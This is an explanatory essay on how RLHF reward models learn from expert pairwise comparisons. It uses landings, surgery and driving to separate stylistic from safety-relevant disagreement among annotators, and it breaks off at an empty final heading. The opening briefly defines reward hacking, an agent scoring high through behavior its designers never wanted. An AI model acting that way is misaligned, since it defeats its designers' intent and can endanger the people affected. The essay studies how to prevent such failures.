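# Telling apart stylistic disagreement and safety-relevant disagreement among expert annotators

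## How a reward learner uses expert comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward behavior that earns more of it. Writing a reward is easy for a board game but hard for landing an aircraft or closing a wound, and a badly written one can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high score through behavior its designers never wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten reward with one that engineers fit to people's judgments. When a task takes years to master, those people are expert annotators, such as pilots, surgeons, and professional drivers. Experts disagree, sometimes over style and sometimes over the risk that somebody gets hurt. Both kinds of disagreement end up in the training data, and the usual way of fitting a reward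 does not separate them.

### Why experts compare

An expert could teach by demonstration, flying the approach while a computer records it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list the drawbacks in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Demonstrations do not reliably identify the reward behind them. Good demonstrations are not always available, and an agent that learns from them struggles to outperform its teacher. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do. Asking experts for preferences instead of demonstrations can also save a great deal of their time, according to *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

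The expert could instead score each landing out of ten, but would have to apply the scale consistently. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) cites evidence that people's answers vary less when they compare two things than when they grade one, partly because a grader must hold an absolute scale in working memory, where it drifts. Using several experts makes the problem worse, since one pilot's seven may be another's five. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) list an advantage of comparisons: researchers can combine answers from many experts without first agreeing on a common scoring system. They also observe that pilots can recognise good handling but cannot always explain why it is good. Comparison is the common choice, although *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* proposes going back to ratings.

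A pairwise judgment records which of two options the expert thought better, but not by how much or why.

### From comparisons to scores

Bewley and colleagues' work on fast jets shows the usual procedure. A simulator produces flights, or trajectories. The computer describes each moment of a flight, roughly one per second, with 30 numbers such as altitude, roll and g-force. An evaluator sees two flights and picks the better one. From many such picks the researchers fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to every moment; the sum over a flight is that flight's score. They then train an agent to raise the score, put its new flights in front of the evaluator, and repeat. (In their experiments formulas stood in for pilots, so that the researchers could check the fitted model against a known answer.)

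Fitting requires an assumption about how scores turn into picks. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring option 1 to option 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of 1 − score of 2) / β))

The constant β, called the temperature, sets how often the evaluator errs. With β = 1 and a score difference of 2, the evaluator picks the better flight with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. As β shrinks toward zero, the probability of picking the higher-scoring flight approaches 1, and as β grows, it approaches 0.5. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) multiplies the score by β, whereas Bewley and colleagues divide by it, so a large β in Lin and Brown's notation means fewer errors.

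To fit the model, a computer adjusts the reward function to make the observed picks as probable as possible. The loss for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave one answer a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.13 when the expert picks that answer and 2.13 when the expert picks the other. The second loss is about 17 times as large, so surprising answers strongly affect the scores.

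Some surprising preferences are mistakes. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had expert users compare behaviors in tasks whose true reward the researchers knew. The experts' preferences went against the true reward 12.8% of the time with an ordinary pairwise interface and 10.8% of the time with a redesigned one. The first rate, about one in eight, is close to what the formula predicts for a score difference of 2 at β = 1, though the actual errors probably cluster on pairs that are nearly equal.

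### What a pooled model can do with a split vote

When several experts disagree about the same pair, the common practice is to pool their answers and fit one reward model to all of them. As Lin and Brown note, most RLHF methods assume that everyone who supplies comparisons has the same values and goals. Under that assumption, a disagreement can arise only because the options are close in quality or the experts' judgments are noisy.

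If a share p of the answers favors option 1, the best fit for that pair sets the score difference divided by β equal to ln(p / (1 − p)). An even split gives zero. A 60:40 split gives about 0.4, which could mean a true difference of 0.4 with β = 1, or a true difference of 2 with β = 5. Votes on a single pair cannot distinguish these cases, because the formula contains only the ratio. Engineers usually fix β in advance, so the score difference alone has to account for the split, and a nearly even split gives the two options nearly equal scores.

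If two pilots each judge the same pair of landings ten times, and one always picks the first landing while the other always picks the second, their pooled answers split ten to ten. That is also the expected split if both had chosen at random. Once the engineer removes the column recording who gave each answer, a reward learner cannot distinguish the pilots' consistent disagreement from random choice.

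When the split is uneven, the score depends on which experts were in the pool. Lin and Brown simulated a data set in which users with one goal contributed ten times as much data as the others, and the fitted reward overvalued the behavior that this majority liked. Training then magnifies the effect. If 55 of 100 pilots prefer one landing, the fitted scores differ by only 0.2, but an agent that maximizes the score will, other things being equal, choose that landing every time.

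### Two landings, two pilots

Suppose two pilots compare two recordings of the same type of jet landing. In one, the touchdown is so smooth that the passengers barely feel it, but it comes 500 meters beyond the aim point. In the other, the touchdown is firm and on the aim point. Pilot A prefers the smooth, long landing, and Pilot B prefers the firm one.

Real pilots hold both preferences. In a 2015 article by NBAA, the US business-aviation association, a business-jet captain treats comfort as part of the job, remarking that if crews landed the way manufacturers do when they measure the shortest possible stopping distance, "the passengers in back likely would never fly with you again." Code7700's *Contaminated Runways*, a page on a website for professional pilots, describes two landings at the same airport that its writer experienced as a passenger. The first was very smooth but ran a little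 long, and the page calls the second, a firm landing with full reverse thrust, "Much better."

Whether the choice matters for safety depends on the runway. *Aircraft Landing Performance and Runway Excursion Mitigation* (2023), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists landing beyond the intended touchdown point among the hazards that raise the risk of an overrun (running off the far end of the runway). Wheel brakes slow an airplane far better than air drag does, so floating above the runway uses up distance while barely slowing the airplane. According to a briefing note by the independent Flight Safety Foundation (2000), an approach 5% too fast lengthens the landing by 10% if the pilot touches down normally and loses the extra speed on the ground, but by 30% if the pilot holds the aircraft off the runway to lose it in the air.

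The FAA's planning factors show how much the runway surface affects landing distance. Suppose the jet's manual gives a landing distance of 900 meters, measured by test pilots on a dry runway. For everyday use, the FAA multiplies that figure by 1.67 on a dry runway, and by 2.2 on a wet, ungrooved one for a jet with reverse thrust. Both factors include a 15% safety margin. The ratio between them, about 1.3, agrees with the typical wet-runway factor of 1.3 to 1.4 in the Flight Safety Foundation's *ALAR Briefing Note 8.4*. The table applies the FAA factors to two invented runways and treats the 500 meters of float as using up runway without slowing the aircraft, which slightly overstates the total.

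| | Long dry runway | Short wet runway |
|---|---|---|
| Runway available | 3,500 m | 2,000 m |
| Distance needed, with safety margin | about 1,500 m | 1,980 m |
| Distance needed, without safety margin | about 1,310 m | about 1,720 m |
| Same, touching down 500 m long | about 1,810 m | about 2,220 m |
| Runway left after the long landing | about 1,690 m | none; about 220 m short |

Pilot A's touchdown gives up distance that nobody needed on the long dry runway, but it puts the aircraft off the end of the short wet one. Under the Flight Safety Foundation and EUROCONTROL's *Global Action Plan for the Prevention of Runway Excursions* (2021), airlines should treat a runway as safety critical when less than 400 meters remain after they have applied every required safety factor. The dry runway here has about 2,000 meters left by that measure and the wet one has 20, so only the wet one is safety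 critical.

The guidance for wet runways also recommends Pilot B's technique. The Flight Safety Foundation's *ALAR Briefing Note 8.5* recommends aiming for the touchdown zone and touching down firmly, since a firm touchdown can reduce hydroplaning, in which a film of water separates the tires from the runway. *Landing on Contaminated Runways*, an entry in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, recommends a touchdown inside the zone that is firm "but not hard", and a go-around if the crew cannot achieve this.

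The global action plan also asks airlines to set touchdown limits and prohibit intentional long landings, with no exception for long runways. Pilot A's landing on the dry runway might therefore break a company rule even though it adds almost no danger. Calling the dry-runway disagreement a matter of taste means only that the choice makes little difference to expected harm. An airline may still have good reasons to want pilots to land the same way on every runway.

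A landing similar to pilot A's happened at Guernsey in April 2024. According to the UK's air accident investigators, the AAIB (2026), the commander of a turboprop carrying 68 people tried to touch down gently. The aircraft floated below ten feet for ten seconds, using about 620 of the 1,463 meters available. It touched down about two-thirds of the way along the runway and ran off the far end at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Neither of the other two pilots on the flight deck had realized how far the aircraft had traveled. Airport cameras had recorded the same aircraft landing beyond the touchdown zone on other occasions in the weeks before, and anyone comparing those recordings only for smoothness could have mistaken the long landings for a matter of style.

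A reward model can score landings on the two runways differently only if its inputs describe the runways. The formula that stood in for a pilot in Bewley and colleagues' landing task penalizes roll, pitch error, g-force and sideways offset, among other things, but has no term for runway length or surface water. That omission is fine in a test of algorithms, but a reward model restricted to those quantities would have to give pilot A's landing the same score on both runways. Adding runway length and wetness to the inputs would fix this, but the engineer would still have to decide what to do when A and B disagree about the wet runway.

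### Two possible mistakes

An engineer who pools the annotators' votes may teach the agent to compromise on a real hazard. If half the annotators reward smoothness and half reward precision, the highest-scoring landing may well be fairly smooth and fairly long, say 250 meters beyond the aim point. On the short wet runway, that leaves less than 30 meters beyond the calculated stopping point, and such calculations are unreliable on wet runways. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Accounting for the Progressive Decrease in Runway Friction* (2026) examined 11 overruns from 2008 to 2022. In all but one, the tires gripped substantially less than the standard figure for a wet runway assumes. Operational errors such as a long touchdown, excess speed or late braking also contributed to all 11. Neither pilot endorsed a landing halfway between their preferences, and it can use up the margin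 that pilot B was protecting.

The opposite mistake is to suppress good practice because it is unfamiliar. Suppose that nine out of ten annotators fly mostly from long dry runways and find firm arrivals clumsy, while the tenth, pilot B, flies from short wet ones. B's answers make up a tenth of the data and contradict the rest. That share is slightly below the ordinary error rate of 12.8% that the interface study measured, so an engineer who discards outliers would have a respectable statistical reason to remove the one annotator whose technique the safety guidance supports. Letting any expert veto a landing they dislike would be a simple safeguard against the compromise, but it would allow pilot A to block the firm landing as easily as pilot B could block the long one.

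## What makes a disagreement stylistic or safety-relevant

An engineer who wants to keep pilot B's technique without also preserving every habit of every pilot has to sort disagreements by the harm at stake. Neither a majority vote nor a single expert's veto can identify which landing is dangerous.

### Two definitions

An option's expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, summed over all the bad outcomes. It depends on the situation, as in the example of the two runways. H(1, s) is the expected harm of option 1 in situation s, and m is the smallest difference in expected harm that counts as material.

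- A disagreement about options 1 and 2 in situation s is stylistic if H(1, s) and H(2, s) differ by less than m and the experts do not dispute this.
- It is safety-relevant if H(1, s) and H(2, s) differ by m or more, or if the experts disagree about whether they do.

Suppose an overrun counts as one unit of harm and m is one in ten million per landing. If touching down 500 meters long on the dry runway adds a one-in-a-billion chance of an overrun, which is below m, the pilots' disagreement is stylistic. On the short wet runway the added chance is large, so the disagreement is safety-relevant. Since the pilots and their preferences are the same in both cases, a person or habit can't be labeled stylistic or safety-relevant independently of the situation.

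The choice of m should depend on how often the agent will face the decision. Over a million landings a year, a threshold of one in ten million lets through at most one extra overrun per decade, while one in 100,000 could let through ten a year. A single pilot would probably never notice either rate. Airlines already reason this way about fuel. Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, point out that a saving too small to matter on one flight becomes considerable across a fleet in a year.

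The clause about disputes covers the case where pilot B suspects a danger and pilot A sees none. B may be wrong, but calling the disagreement stylistic before anyone has checked would assume that A is right. The drawback of this rule is that one mistaken expert can force a check, and a stubborn one can keep a harmless disagreement classified as safety-relevant. The definition also covers shared mistakes. If both pilots think the choice is trivial but the overrun records show otherwise, the disagreement is safety-relevant.

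### Estimates, tolerance and information

A pilot weighing comfort against danger will choose the smooth landing if the extra risk he thinks it carries (his risk estimate) is smaller than the extra risk he would accept for the comfort (his risk tolerance). Suppose A and B now compare the same two landings on a third runway, of medium length, where the danger is less obvious. The figures are invented.

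| What differs | Pilot A, who picks the smooth landing | Pilot B, who picks the firm one | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Thinks it adds a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an overrun; would accept 1 in 100,000 | Thinks it adds 1 in 10,000; would accept 1 in 100,000 | Overrun records, flight tests, simulation |
| Risk tolerance | Thinks it adds 1 in 100,000; would accept 1 in 10,000 | Thinks it adds 1 in 100,000; would accept 1 in 1,000,000 | A decision by whoever answers for the risk |
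| Information | Believes the runway is dry | Has read a report that it is wet | Showing both pilots the report and asking again |

The recorded judgments are identical in all three rows, and asking the same question again would only produce more of them.

Road-safety researchers faced this problem when trying to explain why young drivers crash so often. *The Young Driver Problem versus the Young Problem Driver* (Crettenden and Drummond, 1994) describes studies in which Evans and Wasielewski photographed cars in free-flowing freeway traffic. They found that younger drivers left shorter gaps, and they treated a gap of less than one second as a sign of willingness to take risks. A later reviewer objected that some of those drivers may not have seen the hazard. Questionnaire data suggest that both explanations hold, since drivers aged 16 to 24 rated themselves as less cautious than older drivers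 and also saw less danger in specific driving situations. The distinction matters because hazard training can correct a bad estimate of danger but may do nothing for a driver who knows the danger and accepts it.

One way to isolate risk tolerance is to ask people what probability of harm would change their minds. Mackay, Clark and colleagues did this for bowel surgery in *Risk taking propensity*. After a surgeon joins two ends of bowel, the join may leak. A temporary diverting ileostomy, an opening in the abdomen that carries waste away from the join, reduces the harm a leak can cause. Surgeons scored higher than nurses and patients on general risk-taking, yet they thought the ileostomy worthwhile at a significantly lower risk of a leak. Mackay and colleagues suggest surgeons feel personally responsible when a join leaks. Better leak statistics would not show whose threshold is right, because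 the question is partly who should decide for a patient who has to live with the opening. Some of the gap may still come from estimates, because a surgeon and a patient may have very different ideas of what a leak involves.

A disagreement caused by missing information can look like stubbornness. Degani and Wiener watched an air traffic controller direct a small jet to enter the runway at an intersection partway along, leaving the full length for heavier aircraft. The crew insisted on the full runway, and the controller thought they were being uncooperative. He didn't know that their airline prohibited takeoffs from an intersection, and telling him over the radio might have ended the argument.

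### Principle and preference in surgery

Surgeons distinguish between principles, which residents (surgeons in training) must follow, and preferences, which residents can vary. *Thresholds of Principle and Preference* (Apramian, Cristancho and colleagues, 2015) examined how residents cope with the different ways their teachers perform the same operation. It drew on 56 cases observed over 146 hours, 38 field interviews and 6 formal interviews. Residents had to work out which of a surgeon's habits were principles and which were preferences, and some surgeons treated as preferences what others held firmly as principles. *Exploring the Role of Procedural Variations in Surgical Education* (Apramian, 2015) adds that residents search for these boundaries tacitly, and that surgeons approve of this as a way of learning to adapt.

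*Quasi Normative Error*, an essay on the Association for Academic Surgery's website, describes two thoracic surgeons who each refused to accept the other's way of securing a chest tube, while the trauma surgeons did not care which method a resident used. At most one of the thoracic surgeons can be right that only their own method will do, so the strength of an expert's conviction is weak evidence about harm. It is still a reason to ask why the expert holds that view. Suppose one surgeon always starts removing a tonsil at the lower end because the bleeding is worst there, while another starts at the top because the boundary with the muscle is easier to find there. Each is making a safety claim that somebody could check, unlike a third surgeon who starts at the top out of habit.

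Some of the variation clearly does not come from differences between patients. *The Sequence of Steps* (Galvez-Yanjari, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2023) reports that surgeons vary in how they perform a procedure even in simulation, where every patient is the same, and that variation in the order of steps is the rule. Such variation may still be harmful. The interview study *Factors Affecting Surgical Decision-making* asked surgeons how they choose between "equally fit" procedures, using common conditions for which there was no single standard approach, guideline or top-grade evidence. The lack of a guideline supports calling the choice stylistic only if trials have found the procedures equally safe, and a guideline may be missing because nobody has run the trials.

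Surgeons' preferences also affect how they grade other people. *Staying in the Game* (Apramian, Cristancho and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to 101 cases and 245 hours of observation, looking at how surgeons judge a resident's competence. Residents who did not perform a procedure the surgeon's way reported reprimands, removal from the case and poor appraisals. A surgeon appraising a resident does much the same job as an expert annotator, so some of an annotator's low marks probably mean that the work wasn't done the annotator's way.

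### Procedure and technique in aviation

Airlines put the distinction between procedure and technique in writing. In Degani and Wiener's terms, a procedure is management's specification of the task, who does it, when and how they do it, in what order, and what feedback confirms it. A technique is a pilot's personal method of carrying out a task, added to the procedure. Degani and Wiener studied how the two fit together by interviewing managers and pilots at three major US airlines and riding in the cockpit on more than 200 flights.

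Some techniques make flying safer. When a controller assigned a new altitude, one captain entered it into the autopilot's altitude window, then read it back over the radio from the display. His airline's procedure did not require this order, but reading from the display gave the controller a chance to catch a wrong entry.

Other techniques comply with every procedure and still add risk. US aircraft must normally stay below 250 knots until they reach 10,000 feet, and some pilots disliked the burst of thrust the automatic system then used to accelerate. To make the acceleration gentler for passengers, they set the target speed to 300 knots early, in a mode where the setting had no immediate effect. If a pilot switched modes too soon, the aircraft would break the limit. A crew flying out of Atlanta reported breaking it with a similar technique. The captain had deleted the 250-knot restriction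 from the flight computer and planned to hold the speed down by hand. Turbulence from an aircraft ahead distracted him, he went back to following the computer's guidance, and the aircraft reached about 320 knots. Degani and Wiener therefore argue that a technique can comply with procedure and still be unacceptable, because it may carry an unnecessary risk.

Deviation from a procedure is just as unreliable as a sign of danger. The same researchers heard pilots say "gasoline" when reading the checklist item "fuel" aloud, which is usually harmless. Management can also change whether something is a procedure or a technique without changing the danger. At one airline, pilots noticed that the rule for setting a Boeing 757's bank-angle limiter changed whenever the managers did, until the airline dropped the rule and left the setting to the pilots. The limiter itself worked exactly as before. Written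 rules are useful evidence, but an engineer cannot sort disagreements just by checking whether a manual covers them.

### Style and skill in driving

Driving research uses the word "style" in a way that could mislead an engineer. Elander, West and French (1993), in *Behavioural correlates of individual differences in road traffic crash risk*, distinguish driving skill from driving style. Roughly, skill is how well a person can drive, and style is how that person chooses or is accustomed to drive. Their definition of style, as quoted in *A Systematic Methodology to Evaluate Prediction Models for Driving Style Classification*, includes choice of speed, willingness to overtake, following distance and propensity to commit traffic violations, several of which are plainly safety-relevant. According to *Interconnection between Driving Style, Traffic Locus of Control, and Impulsivity*, researchers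 have linked reckless, anxious and angry driving styles to accidents. A disagreement about driving style can therefore be safety-relevant in the sense defined above.

The distinction between skill and style is still useful because the two can be hard to tell apart in a recording. Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015), in *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, define style as a habitual way of driving characteristic of a driver or group, and argue that it partly depends on skill. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* adopts their definition and excludes panic reactions in a sudden emergency. Annotators who compare clips of ordinary driving mostly see style, and may see none of the skill that would determine how an emergency ends.

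### Cases that strain the definitions

Some habits reduce a safety margin for years without hurting anybody. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 meters per second, so a driver who follows one second behind has a gap of 28 meters. If the car ahead brakes hard and the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react, the follower travels about 42 meters before braking. With equally good brakes, the follower would need about 14 more meters to avoid a collision. The short gap does no harm on trips where nobody brakes hard, but expected harm also includes the trips where somebody does, so the habit is safety-relevant if hard braking is common enough. Similarly, Degani and Wiener repeatedly saw crews ignore the rule that a pilot left alone in the cockpit above 25,000 feet must wear an oxygen mask. The mask is uncomfortable, and it makes no difference unless the cabin loses pressure. An annotator who judges recordings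 by their outcomes will almost never see a reason to prefer the pilot wearing the mask.

A harmless style can also become dangerous when the situation changes. One airline considered having crews extend the wing flaps as soon as the aircraft left the gate. The pilots could not see under the wing, so they would have had to rely on a ground worker's salute that the area was clear. The salute was dependable at large stations, where many people surrounded a wide-body aircraft. Pilots trusted it less at remote stations with part-time ground crews, and in one incident a cargo cart reached the aircraft after the salute. Early and late flap extension might therefore differ only in style at large stations but differ in risk at remote ones. A reward learner trained only on comparisons from large stations would have no evidence of that risk. A fixed habit is not a general solution either, because operators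 can go wrong by following a procedure that no longer fits the situation or by trying to adapt it and failing (Dekker, 2003, *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*).

The compromise landing on the wet runway was risky because pilot A's landing was already dangerous there, but averaging two safe methods can also create a hazard. Suppose a truck has stalled in the middle of a wide, empty road. One driver passes three meters to the left of its center and the other three meters to the right. Let x be the car's sideways position in meters, with the truck's center at zero. If an engineer scores each driver's preference as the negative square of the distance from that driver's favorite line, the scores are −(x + 3)² and −(x − 3)². Their average is −x² − 9, which is highest at x = 0, in the middle of the truck.

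Both drivers would have rejected the middle path if anyone had asked them to compare it with a clean pass. The problem arises because the reward function can have only one peak, because the comparisons never include the middle path, or both. A more flexible reward function, trained on examples that include collisions, could represent the two routes separately. Left and right carry equal risk here, so the disagreement is stylistic, and an engineer can safely pick either side but not the average of the two.

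Altimeter settings are a real example of two conventions with the same property. Degani and Wiener describe two settings, QFE, which shows height above the airport, and QNH, which shows height above sea level. At an airport 1,000 feet above sea level, a pilot who wants to stop descending 300 feet above the runway levels off at a reading of 300 with QFE and 1,300 with QNH. An altimeter set halfway between the two would read 500 on the runway, so a pilot waiting for 300 would hit the ground first.

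Airlines face the blending problem when they merge. Degani and Wiener advise them to choose one set of procedures, because a "floating compromise" would keep changing and confuse everyone. Even with one set of procedures, crews can mix in the old one. After one airline redesigned its checklists, a pilot reported that crews under pressure sometimes went back to the old calls. They missed steps, often the check that the landing gear was down, which the old procedure had joined to the landing check and the new one had separated. The pilot also blamed the length of the new checklist, so mixing was probably only part of the cause.

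Disagreeing over two sound methods can cause an error even when nobody mixes them. In another report, a captain and a first officer each had a way to make the flight computer start a descent early. The captain would tell it to expect the use of anti-ice equipment, and the first officer would move the target point five miles closer. They spent so long disagreeing that they started down late, descended at 6,000 feet per minute and still crossed the required point 250 to 500 feet too high.

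Finally, some habits are safe only for skilled people. Late braking might be merely a matter of style for a racing driver, who may be able to brake later for a corner than most people could. However, an analysis on the website Science Serving Society found that holders of racing licenses had more violations and crashes on ordinary roads than other drivers. They also drove more, but that did not explain the whole difference. Skill may have encouraged them to drive aggressively, or racing may attract people who take risks anyway; the comparison cannot separate the two.

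For a reward learner, the relevant skill is the agent's rather than the expert's, because the agent will do the braking. Expected harm depends on who carries out the option as well as on the road and the weather, so the situation s has to include the agent's ability.

### What annotators believe the agent can do

Two experts may agree about the road, the odds and the acceptable risk, and still disagree because they make different assumptions about how well the agent drives. Their risk estimates then differ, but crash records from human drivers will not resolve the difference. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from the edge. The cliff road is better if the agent drives perfectly, but the long road is better if it wobbles. An annotator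 who prefers the cliff road because they expect the agent to drive perfectly may teach it to drive off the edge.

Their model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each option's score with the summed advantages of its actions, counting later ones less. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average at that moment, assuming the agent then behaves as the annotator imagines. Suppose a risky action either wins or loses a point, while a safe one earns zero. An annotator who expects the agent to lose 40% of the time values the risky action at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and prefers it, while one who expects it to lose 60% of the time values the risky action at −0.2 and prefers the safe one.

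Dandekar and colleagues also show that, in a simplified setting with error-free preferences, if the annotator misjudges the value of one action by an amount d, the trained agent loses at most d / (1 − γ). The number γ, below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the loss could reach 100 times d in the worst case.

They then simulated annotators in a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and the annotators either knew that rate or assumed something else. The table gives the trained agent's average score.

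| Agent's rate of random actions | Annotator assumes no random actions | Annotator assumes the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Annotators who knew the agent's limits usually produced better results in this experiment. When annotators lacked this knowledge, the two clumsiest agents learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell. At a rate of 0.1, however, annotators who wrongly assumed a perfect agent produced the better result.

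The same researchers ran a driving study in the CARLA simulator to find out whether real people think about the agent. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking smoothly, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and both clips in a pair followed the same path for the same length of time. One clip in each pair was faster but left less room for mistakes, and the other was more cautious.

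After attention checks, 146 participants remained, and the researchers randomly dropped eight to leave 46 in each group. They averaged only the answers each person gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you drew one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

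The participants were not expert annotators, and the analysis excluded more than two-fifths of the people recruited. A crash video might also make someone more cautious about all driving, not just about this car. As a partial check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate the safety concerns in their replies. Replies from the crash group got lower ratings, which suggests that the video changed what people thought of the car, though a general fright could have affected those replies too.

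Experts may be more vulnerable to this problem than ordinary drivers, since a pilot who can rescue a late, fast approach may judge the recording as though the agent could too. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the agent's known limits and showing them a representative sample of its current behavior, including failures. A sample chosen to make the agent look good would bias the judgments toward whatever the engineer wanted. The sample also needs to be replaced regularly, because when an agent improves during training, the earlier judgments date from a time when people had good reason to expect it to crash.

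## What experts know but cannot say

An engineer can sort a disagreement by asking the pilots for their reasons only if they know why they prefer one landing to another and can put it into words. Research on expertise gives reason to doubt both. If pilot B mentions the wet runway and pilot A mentions the passengers, those explanations may be wrong or incomplete.

### Recognition without words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a person can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do or choose but cannot fully put into words. Experts can also rely on it when they make judgments.

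In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting crews make decisions when they have no time to deliberate. As Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognized the fire as a familiar kind, and a plausible action came to mind. He then imagined carrying it out. If it worked in his imagination, he did it. If he saw a flaw, he tried to repair the plan, and he moved on to the next most plausible action only when he couldn't. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. The recognition depends on a large store of remembered patterns, which for a chess master may number 50,000 to 100,000.

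A commander who considered only one option may have no comparison to report when asked why he preferred it. An expert annotator sees two options, but may still recognize that one is wrong before working out why.

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they used. Some cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program. If someone had asked the nurses to compare two babies and give a reason before those interviews, a blank answer would have been weak evidence against their judgment.

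### Reasons that do not explain the choice

People who do offer a reason may be wrong about it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

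In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon," and later named a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs doubled the rate of target answers such as "Tide," from 10% to 20% on average. The students could recall the pairs but almost never gave them as the reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. People also blamed things that had no effect. When a power saw ran outside a film showing, 55% of viewers thought the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, though it had no detectable effect on any rating.

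Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice infer what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would, rather than recalling their own thinking. The explanation is right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A pilot who dislikes the jolt of a firm landing might therefore sincerely cite stress on the landing gear, because pilots ought to care about that.

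The evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. None of the participants were experts judging their own trade. Nearly thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that the article was among the most cited in consciousness studies but that no experimental program was continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), in the journal *Philosophy*, objects that the stocking study tested whether shoppers knew the psychological causes of their decision, not whether they could observe the decision itself. That may defend introspection, but an engineer still needs to know the cause.

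### What surgeons leave out

Surgical training relies heavily on experts describing procedures completely and accurately (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*). Several studies have measured how much the experts leave out. They use cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for drawing out the cues and decisions behind skilled work.

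For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterward each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and added anything that seemed to be missing. An interviewer who had watched the recordings then asked them what they did and decided at each stage. From these interviews the researchers listed 26 essential steps and, separately, the decisions, then checked the filmed lessons against both lists.

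While teaching, the surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps, explained how to perform only 26% to 50% of them, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions. One decision on the list is how much the surgeon can push without causing harm, which is the kind of judgment an engineer would want an annotator to explain.

These percentages are rough. The lists combined what all three surgeons said, so a surgeon could lose marks for not mentioning a decision that only a colleague makes, and some apparent omissions may really be differences in practice. On the other hand, the lists omit any knowledge that none of the surgeons managed to put into words.

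A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), compared what experts said with and without prompting about cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts teaching the procedure left out, on average, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on a list that drew on interviews with three other surgeons. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. In interviews, they described 20 of the 46 items on the list without prompting and 31 with it, which still left out about a third.

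Prompting could also produce reasons of the kind that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave. One check is whether the recovered knowledge helps other people. Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45% over instruction based on other kinds of task analysis, though he co-authored the colonoscopy study and is not a neutral judge of the method. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* cites research on hip replacement in which such training led to faster operations with fewer errors. These gains suggest that the interviews recover something useful, but they can't show that each reason an expert gave was the one that guided the expert's actions.

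The method is too slow to use on every pairwise judgment. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy analysis. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* allows three to six months and typically more than 15 experts, who describe errors they have made or seen and identify the step that matters most for the patient. Video can help experts remember. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine experts clips of heart bypass operations and identified 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls from the interviews. Reward learning already has recordings that experts could be shown, so an engineer could reserve such interviews for the pairs on which experts disagree most.

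### When intuition deserves trust

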